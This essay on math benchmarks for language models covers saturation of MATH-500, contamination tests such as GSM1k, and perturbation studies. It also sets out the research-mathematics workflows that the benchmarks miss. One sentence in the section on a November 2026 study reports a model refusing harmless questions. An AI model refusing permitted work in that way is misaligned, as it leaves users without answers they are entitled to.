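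A model's MATH score can depend on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *MATH-500 Benchmark*, gives GPT-5 99.4% and OpenAI's o3 99.2%, while Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) gives them 96.0% and 94.6%. The two testing companies may have used different settings and different samples of 500 problems. The 3.4-point difference for GPT-5 is as large as the gap between first and seventeenth place on Vals AI's leaderboard.

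Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a general measure in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divide the gap between the first and fifth best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, then convert the result into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means complete saturation. Desai and colleagues' rule instead compares the best model with the median one, so it depends on how many weak models are in the study. Akhtar and colleagues report leading MATH-500 scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. If those are the first and fifth best scores, the index is 0.92, which is in their top category of "very high" saturation.

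That index depends heavily on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions so that very large benchmarks don't dominate their comparison. This treats MATH-500 as if it had about 22 questions. With all 500, the index would drop to 0.14, which they would call low. Under either choice, the top and fifth models don't differ by more than chance.

Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but it also means that readers can't use the scores to tell which leading model would be more useful in research. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* makes a similar point about factor analysis, a method that looks for shared abilities behind scores on many tests. If all the models in a comparison have nearly the same score, there is almost no variation to analyse.

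### Who still reports it

Vals AI warned in May 2025 that MATH might soon be unable to separate the best models, and that a new, private test might be needed because models could have trained on the public questions. By January 2026 it had archived the benchmark and stopped running it on new models. Gemini 3 Pro led the last table with 96.4%.

Google's July 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, measures mathematics with the 2025 AIME and an in-house test called HiddenMath-Hard instead of MATH. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5% on the AIME and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0%, a gap of about 70 points. On Vals AI's MATH questions, versions of the same two models were 12 points apart.

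Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, checked published results in August 2026 and found no MATH-500 score for any of four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max). They note that developers may drop a benchmark for reasons other than saturation, such as cost or marketing. India's Sarvam AI still reports MATH-500 results, and its Sarvam-105B scores 98.6%, within the margin of error of Artificial Analysis's figure for GPT-5.

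Sarvam-105B scores far below the leading models on harder tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions in many subjects, it scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. Inkling, one of the models Agarwal and Jain chose as closer in scale to the Indian models, scored 46.0%. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't test mathematical research either, and the developers ran these evaluations themselves. But someone who saw only the MATH-500 score would have had no reason to expect a gap this large.

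The MATH-500 subset is still useful to researchers who work with small models. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) tests ways of choosing the best of 64 solutions written by a seven-billion-parameter model. The model scored between 71.2% and 81.6% depending on the method, a range well beyond what noise would explain. But the top two methods differed by only 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 5 points for a difference at that level.

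The written solutions, which MATH's scoring ignores, also still contain some information about a model's ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has judges compare pairs of correct solutions to questions that strong models already solve, and uses the results to estimate how capable the models are. The comparisons improved the estimates, but helped less when the researchers kept only questions that more of the models could solve. The researchers suggest that a strong model's correct solution is easiest to tell from a weak model's on problems that some of the weaker models get wrong.

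## GSM1k and altered problems: whether high scores show reasoning

Frieder and colleagues granted that GSM8K and MATH scores indicate reasoning ability, but a model trained on the test problems can also score well by remembering the answers. To tell the two apart, researchers have either written new problems like the old ones or altered the old ones so that the remembered answer is wrong.

### A thousand new problems

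Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, commissioned GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how people wrote it without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. In one of the new problems, Lee buys six Delta shares at $40 each and wants to know what price to sell them at to make $24.

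The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of the 1,419 that remained, 1,375 passed a further audit. The team then dropped another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, because models do worse with bigger numbers, which left 1,205 problems.

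A lower score on the new problems would prove little if they were harder than the old ones, so the team compared the two sets in several ways. Nineteen people looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and earned a reward for spotting the new one. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Guessing would give a result at least that far from 20% about one time in nine, so the sets look nearly alike to people.

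Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder and perhaps slightly easier, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Two models trained on data older than GSM8K, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models of that period solve few problems of either kind.

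### Who did worse on the new problems

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed this gap at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed it to a lesser extent. The leading models of mid-2024 did about equally well on both, and several of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k.

Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. A model that had only memorised answers would have failed almost all of them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model with an inflated score can still reason, only less well than the score suggests.

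They offered two explanations for the leading models' small gaps. The companies may have kept test problems out of their training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at this kind of problem that having seen the test made no difference. The team leaned towards the second explanation because of Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without a gap. Mistral seems unlikely to have screened the training data for only its largest model.

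### How much of the gap is memory

A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text, and it tends to assign a higher one to text it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues used this to look for signs of memorisation. For each GSM8K test problem they calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>&lt;i</sub>),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each successive piece of the text, given everything before it, and c is the number of characters. Dividing by c makes long and short problems comparable.

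Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K test problems tended to have a larger gap between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Each extra percentage point of gap was associated with an increase of about 0.012 in the average log-likelihood per character, which makes the exact text of a 200-character problem about 11 times as probable.

The strength of the link is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a p-value of 0.03. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If the main text is right, r² would be only 0.13. That fits better with the paper's other rank correlation, a Kendall's tau of 0.29, since tau is usually about two thirds of Spearman's correlation.

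The link leaves most of the variation unexplained, and some models don't fit it. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but did not assign especially high probability to the test problems. Its developers trained it using a second model that scored reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the second model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned very high probability to the test problems but had almost no gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

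*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores would also appear if the matching was imperfect or if models had adapted to GSM8K's style of writing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the GSM1k study supports a concern about exposure but doesn't separate contamination from other explanations. The checks with people make it unlikely that GSM1k is much harder overall, but they can't show whether weaker models had picked up GSM8K's style, which would be a milder form of the same problem.

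*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence of memorisation. It applied a contamination test to four small open models, and the test flagged between 21% and 78% of the GSM8K problems and between 26% and 71% of the MATH problems, depending on the model. When the arithmetic operations in the same GSM8K problems were redefined, creating a version that could not have been in any training data, the contamination score was zero for every model.

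We can know that a model has seen a problem without knowing how much that raised its score. *DCR* (2025) proposes a correction that multiplies the score by one minus an estimate of contamination. For Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, this lowers the score from 59.5% to 38.0%. In effect, the correction discounts the contaminated share of the model's right answers entirely. That is probably too harsh, since no model in Zhang and colleagues' study lost more than 8 points on problems it had never seen.

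### Millions of lookalikes

Developers can also raise GSM8K scores without training a model on any test problems. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as short computer programs. Each request included one of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and asked for ten more like it, which produced an average of over 1,600 similar problems for each training problem. The dataset cost about $3,600 to generate at GPT-3.5's commercial prices, and nobody checked whether the solutions were right.

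Training on this data raised the score of Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2%. The researchers then followed OpenAI's 2021 method and added a verifier of the same size to choose among 48 attempts at each problem. Together, the two models scored 81.5%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5, which generated the training data. A model with 125 million parameters scored 63.1% without a verifier, more than OpenAI's much larger 2021 system scored with one.

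Memorised test problems are unlikely to explain this. Of 11 million distinct questions in the training data, only 22 shared a run of 13 words with a test question, although this kind of search can miss reworded copies. More likely, the models learned one narrow kind of problem very thoroughly. The 1.3-billion-parameter pair also scored 75.6% on SVAMP, another set of simple arithmetic word problems, so the skill carried over to similar questions. That result doesn't show whether it would carry over to algebra or geometry, let alone to proofs.

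GSM1k would probably not expose this kind of narrowness. Its problems resemble GSM8K's by design, so a model trained on millions of similar problems should do well on both. A small gap between the two scores is therefore good evidence that a model hasn't simply memorised the answers, but weak evidence that its ability extends beyond grade school word problems.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple instead turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates whose names and numbers could change. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 problems in all, and tested 25 models. Every version needs the same steps as the original, so a model that understands the problem should do equally well on all of them.

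Other variants were longer. In one template, a call from a phone booth costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, and the solver has to find the cost of a 60-minute call, which is 6 + 25 = 31 dollars. Another version adds two clauses, a second price cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The call then costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = 24 dollars before the discount and $18 after it.

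The last variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a sentence that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table gives the scores of six of the models, in per cent.

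| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The paper attracted a lot of criticism. The columns of the table support different conclusions.

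Changing the names and numbers had a small effect. Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, but often by only a few points. The researchers also stressed that scores varied between the 50 sets of 100 problems. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But its scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance alone would produce about 4 if a model had a 79% probability of solving each problem.

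Ivanova and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2025, arguing that several of the results were not statistically significant. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that this conclusion follows from the critics' assumptions but rejected those assumptions. They replied that an ideal reasoner shouldn't have a 79% chance of solving a grade school problem, because it should either understand the problem and get every version right or not understand it and get every version wrong. This is a fair description of an ideal reasoner, but few people would meet the standard, since people make careless mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues think such mistakes are very rare on problems this easy.

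Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. They found a significant change in only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference the Apple team had thought unimportant. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. They argue that trouble with big numbers is a failure of arithmetic and shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

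This result doesn't show that changing the numbers has no effect. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect. A consistent decline across most models is some evidence of a real effect, even if few of the individual declines are statistically significant. The tests also included no model with more than 30 billion parameters and none of the most recent models. The dispute matters little for strong models, because their scores dropped only slightly, with GPT-4o losing a tenth of a point.

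Adding clauses to the problems greatly lowered the small models' scores, but this may only mean that longer problems are harder. The same change barely affected o1-preview, which scored 94.0% on the longest problems. That would be odd if the model could only imitate familiar solutions.

### An irrelevant sentence

Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered scores far more, and the statistical objections don't affect this result. Phi-3-mini's score fell by about 65 points. Even o1-preview, the best model in the study, got more than a fifth of these problems wrong. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off everything and got $261.90.

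Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight solved versions of the same problem before the one with the extra sentence. The examples made clear which steps the answer needed, but Llama 3 8B still did no better. Some weaker models improved a lot, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

One could defend the models by pointing out that school problems rarely include useless information. A reader may reasonably wonder why a question mentions that five kiwis are small, and a few of the added sentences are confusing. For example, a problem about the difference in cost between loaves and muffins mentions that the buyer plans to give some of them away, which could make a careful reader hesitate too. The kiwi answer is harder to excuse, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

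The models had probably learned to use every number in the question, which works on GSM8K. This habit barely lowers GSM8K scores, so the scores don't show whether a model has it. Developers can also train a model out of the habit without making it better at anything else. About a third of the TinyGSM problems include irrelevant information to do this.

### When the old method stops working

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves its solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a small change to the wording makes the method useless. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple version can be solved in the same way as the original. The hard version looks almost as similar to the original, but needs a different and more difficult solution. Both versions have a different answer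 from the original.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten ways to choose three neighbours, one for each possible middle person, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. Any of the ten people could be second, and their two neighbours could go first and third in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 ways. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

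Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied only the condition that the three people sit consecutively and gave the original problem's answer of 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

The scores below, in per cent, are for models without access to a calculator or other tools.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
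| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple changes made almost no difference to the scores of the three reasoning models at the top. This is strong evidence that they weren't reciting answers, because the answers had changed. Memory does account for most of the score of MetaMath 13B, an older and much weaker model, on problems from MATH's training set. It solved 32.3% of the original problems but only 7.3% of them after a simple change. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% before the change and 7.8% after it.

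All of the models did much worse on the hard changes. As Huang and colleagues say, part of the drop has nothing to do with memorisation, because the hard versions are harder by design. To estimate how much memorisation contributed, they read 20 of each model's mistakes and blamed it for about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but they suggest that a substantial minority of the errors came from applying a known method without checking whether it still fitted.

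When the researchers also gave models the original problem and its solution as an example, nearly every model did better on the simple versions. On the hard versions, the example helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and most models had a net gain of less than five points.

This weakness matters more for the larger claim than anything in the GSM8K experiments. Most mathematics uses known methods, and a large part of the skill is noticing when one doesn't apply. A model can score well on MATH by knowing the right method, and few of the problems test whether it can tell when not to use it.

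### One try and sixteen

These studies tested models that are now old. Zhang and colleagues tested commercial models between April and July 2024, and the MATH-Perturb paper came out in February 2025. New GSM1k scores would be harder to interpret, because Scale AI promised to publish the problems by June 2025 and later models may have trained on them.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues from November 2026, examines a similar issue in current models using 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with changes such as new names, a new order of clauses or a different picture. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. The questions are meant to be embarrassing for a model to miss, and the team kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

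Each of 18 models answered each question six times. The usual score is the chance of being right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would give 16 right answers in a row, four to each of the four questions in a family. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% and 92.4% on the two measures, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

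A drop like this comes partly from multiplying probabilities. A model with an independent 97.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its mistakes clustered on a few questions that it missed nearly every time. Weaker models were more erratic. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

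Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture, accounted for 73% of wrong answers and have little to do with GSM8K. On the 40 families in the mathematics and algorithms category, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strict measure, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored 97.5%. But only eight of these families are about arithmetic or mathematical concepts. The others include sorting lists, editing strings and following formatting rules.

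Models still sometimes make the mistake that led to the 1/12 in the round-table problem. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that had changed and answered the well-known version of the question, or accepted a false premise. This now seems to be rare on easy questions, where the best models make few mistakes of any kind. Kelly and colleagues also found that the variants were about as difficult for models as the originals, and that failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. One would not expect this pattern from models that had learned particular questions.

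The good results depend on letting the model work through the problem. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when its reasoning effort was set to low. Small models accounted for nearly all of the 132 failures on simple text procedures, and in 42 of the 132 the model reached the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

### What kind of reasoning

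Whether these results show reasoning depends on the definition. Mirzadeh and colleagues define it as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, so copying doesn't count. By that definition, most of the models in the GSM1k study could reason to some degree, since they solved new problems. A stricter definition requires the same result however the question is worded. Even the best models of 2024 did not meet it, but the best models of 2026 come close on easy questions.

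So Frieder and colleagues' first claim is right for strong models, but the reasoning involved is short and the problems are self-contained. Small models that could solve ordinary GSM8K problems often failed when two clauses were added. The questions supply every fact the solver needs and, in GSM8K, hardly any others. Models that had learned to expect this made mistakes when a single useless fact was added.

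The problems also have known answers, so a model, like a contestant, can begin with the method that usually works on similar questions. That method no longer worked on the hard versions of the problems in MATH-Perturb, and o1-mini's score fell by 16 points.

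## Mathematicians' workflows: what the two datasets leave out

Solving problems set by someone else is only one part of a research mathematician's work. To support their claim about mathematical practice, Frieder and colleagues surveyed about 30 mathematical datasets and compared them with the other parts. Most of their criticisms apply to nearly all of the datasets. GSM8K and MATH come up so often because developers used them the most.

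### Two ways to be difficult

Frieder and colleagues distinguish two sources of difficulty in mathematics. One is the level of abstraction, meaning how many layers of definitions a person has to understand before the question makes sense. For example, a question in algebraic geometry may be about a space in which every point represents a curve. The reader has to know what a curve is, and then how to treat a family of curves as a single geometric object.

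The other is the sophistication of the proof, meaning how much ingenuity it takes to find. IMO problems are high on sophistication and low on abstraction. A good 15-year-old can understand them, but very few people can solve them in the time allowed.

GSM8K problems require little ingenuity or abstraction. MATH has some problems that take ingenuity, but it stays within school mathematics, so its most abstract objects are things like complex numbers. Frieder and colleagues wanted datasets that fill the gap between these tests and research, with difficulty rising in steps. They suggested functional analysis as a test of abstraction and partial differential equations as a test of long, intricate calculation.

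People can be much better at research mathematics than at competition problems, or the reverse. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* (2025), Emily Riehl describes failing to make the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad in high school. She is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University and works on category theory.

### Right or wrong

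A mark of zero doesn't show how a model failed. A mathematician would like to know whether the model misread the question, cited a theorem that doesn't exist or dropped a minus sign in the last line, because these mistakes call for different amounts of distrust. By late 2024, only a few datasets graded answers more finely than right or wrong. Two of them, TheoremQA and ARB, used three-point and five-point scales, and two others labeled the kind of mistake.

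Frieder and colleagues recommended going further. They wanted experts to label the errors in each answer and the rating to follow from those labels, with full marks for an answer that has none. They admitted that this is expensive, since few people can judge advanced mathematics and those few often disagree. They also thought the models of the time were too weak at mathematics to do the marking. So the complaint about right-or-wrong marking is fair, but the dataset makers had a good reason to use it.

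### Six kinds of question

Almost every dataset in the survey consists of textbook-like questions. Frieder and colleagues list six types of question that a mathematical assistant should be able to handle:

1. Curriculum questions with well-defined answers, including calculations, word problems, contest problems and proofs.
2. Questions about proofs themselves, such as what other strategies could prove the same statement, or whether a proof that something exists also gives a way to find it.
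3. Requests for explanation and intuition, often by way of an example or a counterexample.
4. Retrieval, such as recalling a definition, naming a half-remembered theorem or finding out whether anyone has already proved a statement.
5. Checking a draft proof or filling in its gaps, much as a coding assistant does for a programmer.
6. Translation between ordinary mathematical writing and the formal languages that proof-checking software can read.

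GSM8K and MATH contain only the first type, and only the part of it that ends in a short answer that a program can match. This excludes most requests for an example, which usually have infinitely many correct answers. *Large Language Models for Mathematicians* (Frieder, Berner and colleagues, 2023) includes a case in which ChatGPT was asked for a function that is continuous at exactly one point. It offered x² everywhere except at 0, where the value jumps to 1, and said that the function was continuous only at 0. In fact, 0 is the only point where it is not continuous. Someone who has taken a first course in analysis would see this at once. A program that compared the answer with a stored one would reject it, but would also reject most correct answers.

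They also distinguish three types of session, in which the user asks only the question, supplies background such as the notation or the relevant chapter of a book, or works through the problem with the model in a conversation. Nearly all the datasets used only bare questions. CheckMate, in which mathematicians converse with models and rate them, was a rare exception. Developers have often run GSM8K and MATH with worked examples in the prompt, which is a form of background, but the examples only show the model what an answer should look like, whereas a mathematician's own notes can give it information about the problem.

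### Looking up a sequence

The larger complaint is about workflows, the sequences of steps that mathematicians commonly follow in a given kind of research task. Every field shares the workflow of searching the literature, which Frieder and colleagues break into identifying an object to search for, finding work that describes it, and judging whether that work is relevant to the problem.

Researchers can use the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences for one version of this search. A researcher who is counting something works out the first few cases, types in the numbers, and gets a list of places where the sequence has appeared before.

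In one of the MATH problems described earlier, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver counts the different pairs he could pick. The problem ends with the answer, 7, but a researcher would probably go on to ask what happens with other numbers of marbles.

1. Keep the yellow marbles and vary the number of single coloured ones. With none, there is one possible pair (two yellows). With one there are two pairs, then 4, 7 and 11.
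2. Type 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 into the encyclopedia. One match is the "lazy caterer" sequence, the largest number of pieces that someone can make from a pancake with no cuts, one cut, two cuts and so on.
3. Decide whether this is a coincidence. Each new cut adds one piece, plus one more for every earlier cut that it crosses, so the number of pieces is one, plus the number of cuts, plus the number of crossings. The number of pairs is one (two yellows), plus the pairs with a single yellow marble, plus the pairs with none. Each coloured marble therefore corresponds to a cut, and each pair of coloured marbles to a crossing.

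The connection holds, so anything known about pancakes now applies to marbles. This example is trivial, but results of this kind can save a researcher months of work.

Step 3 is the hard one in practice. Someone who had stopped at 1, 2, 4, 7 would also have matched the tribonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the three before it and the next one is 13. Frieder and colleagues give the sequence 1, 4, 44, which turns up in counting paths through certain lattices and as the running product of every other Lucas number (1, 4, 11, 29 and so on). The researcher can check whether the fourth case is 44 × 29 = 1,276, though for many problems that case is too big to compute. Even a long match is not a proof. If we mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the greatest number of regions runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 rather than 32.

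Most mathematical objects are also much harder to look up than a list of integers. A researcher with an unusual notion of distance between functions may suspect that somebody has already studied it under another name, with a different but equivalent definition. Frieder and colleagues hoped that language models could make such objects searchable, as the encyclopedia does for lists of integers. They suggested taking training examples from existing papers, since every citation in a proof records a relevant earlier result that somebody found.

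### Bounding a solution

Their other main example comes from differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time. Most of these equations have no solution that anyone can write as a formula, so researchers often settle for showing that the solution can't grow too fast. A standard way to do this is to find an "energy", a single number that measures the size of the solution, and bound its growth.

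Take two quantities x and y that change at the rates

x′ = x − xy², y′ = x²y.

Here x′ means the rate at which x is changing at each moment. The workflow then goes as follows.

1. Choose an energy. The obvious first guess is E = x² + y², because if E stays finite then so do x and y.
2. Compute its rate of change. By the chain rule, E′ = 2x·x′ + 2y·y′ = 2x² − 2x²y² + 2x²y². The complicated terms cancel, leaving E′ = 2x².
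3. Bound the rate. Since x² is never more than x² + y², we get E′ ≤ 2E.
4. Apply Gronwall's lemma, which turns a bound on the rate into a bound on the quantity. Here it gives E(t) ≤ E(0)·e<sup>2t</sup>, where E(0) is the energy at the start.

The solution therefore can't go to infinity in a finite time, which may be all the researcher needed. But the bound is often very loose. If x and y both start at 1, it allows E to reach about 970 million by time 10.

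So the researcher goes back to step 1 and, if y is positive, can try G = x² + y² − 2 ln y. Its rate of change is 2x² − 2y′/y = 2x² − 2x² = 0, so G is constant. Starting from x = y = 1, G stays at 2, which keeps y below 1.78 and the old energy E below 3.2. The first bound allowed values in the hundreds of millions.

Steps 2 to 4 are routine, and computer algebra can do much of the work. Finding G is the creative part, and the equations give few clues to it. Frieder and colleagues say that a mathematician typically wants an assistant here to help try various guesses for the energy. They thought 2024 models could already attempt this in conversation, though with many mistakes.

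A MATH problem can look quite similar to the energy argument above. One asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where ab = 8 and a > b. Its solution also finds a bound by rewriting an expression in a more manageable form, and the inequality involved is harder than any in the energy argument.

### What a contest problem takes care of

Every MATH problem has a known answer, so a solution can be checked by comparison, which a researcher can't do with a new result. Both bounds in the example above are correct, but one is nearly useless, and only someone who knows what the bound is for can judge whether it is good enough.

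Contest problems also almost never contain false claims. If the task is to find a smallest value, one exists. Mathematicians with a new conjecture alternate between trying to prove it and looking for a counterexample, and a failed attempt at one gives them hints for the other. Part of the skill is deciding when to switch, and no MATH problem gives a model a reason to make that decision.

Researchers also have to choose their tools. Frieder and colleagues describe the problem of deciding whether a tangled loop of string can be worked into a plain circle without cutting it. A researcher can draw the loop as a flat diagram and try to remove the crossings with a standard set of moves, but some loops can only be untangled this way by adding crossings first, so a computer search that always tries to simplify will get stuck on them. Drawing the loop on a grid avoids this problem, but the diagrams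 and moves are more complicated. The researcher has to choose between the two before doing any mathematics that a benchmark would mark, and the choice also affects which software or type of model is suitable for the search.

MATH and GSM8K also leave out sustained work on a single project. When OpenAI announced its 2025 IMO result, its researcher Alexander Wei estimated how long top humans need per problem on successive tests. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) reproduces his estimates: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, one minute for MATH, ten for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. A modest research project might take six months of full-time work, or around 60,000 minutes. That is about 600 times as long as an IMO problem, which in turn takes about 100 times as long as a MATH problem. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since a long project consists partly of many short problems. But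 mathematicians also have to choose those problems, remember what has already failed, and sometimes give up on a plan after weeks of work.

Finally, a researcher has to judge what is worth proving. Frieder and colleagues illustrate this with low-dimensional topology, the study of shapes in up to four dimensions. Topologists often construct an invariant (a number or algebraic object that stays the same when a shape is deformed) before they know its uses, and then look for problems they could solve with it. Frieder and colleagues say this takes "sophisticated intuition and a global vision". They were pessimistic about turning some of this into data, because a model would need examples of many combinations of steps, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the workflow.

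David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine learning company, describes the same skill from his own experience in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). He writes that his second-best theorem was "shockingly easy to prove" and also easy to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true, then finding definitions that made it simple to express. Other people adopted the definitions, which ended up in a 700-page book, and Bessis used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. He adds that research isn't always like this.

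### Theorems and understanding

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for his work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, rejected the assumption made so far that the point of mathematicians' work is to get theorems. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he argues that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to understand and think more clearly about mathematics. He criticises what he calls the definition-theorem-proof model, in which mathematicians start from axioms and seek proofs of important statements, partly because it doesn't explain where the questions come from.

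Thurston compared the fixation on results to a beginner with a computer who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then finds he didn't really want them. He made a similar point about the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough for any flat map). Many mathematicians were unhappy when Appel and Haken proved it with a massive computation. Thurston thought the mathematicians mostly didn't doubt the proof but wanted one they could understand.

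Thurston's best evidence is an episode from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He insists that plenty of good questions remained. But his papers were hard to read without his background, and other people in the field wanted to understand things themselves and get credit for their own theorems. Measured by theorems, his work was a great success, but the number of people who understood foliations fell.

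When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to do better by sending notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Seminars would still get stuck for three weeks on the details of one section.

Thurston's essay helps explain why the workflows are missing from the data. He estimates that one expert can often explain a significant proof to another in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper, which takes hours or days to read. In person, people draw pictures, wave their hands and ask each other questions, and little of this gets written down. Frieder and colleagues similarly complain that textbooks and articles present the finished proof and leave out how anyone found it.

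Thurston's view deserves somewhat less weight, however. He was defending his own work, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had cited that work as an example of a "grand insight" whose proof was never fully published. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* warned that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from what was enough for him. Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor's *As Thurston Says* compares his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who describe their work very differently. Bessis, who agrees with Thurston, complains that under the profession's unwritten rules, mathematicians get no credit for definitions and the best jobs go to those who prove the hardest theorems. If he is right about those rules, theorem-proving is a large part of mathematical practice, whether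 or not it should be.

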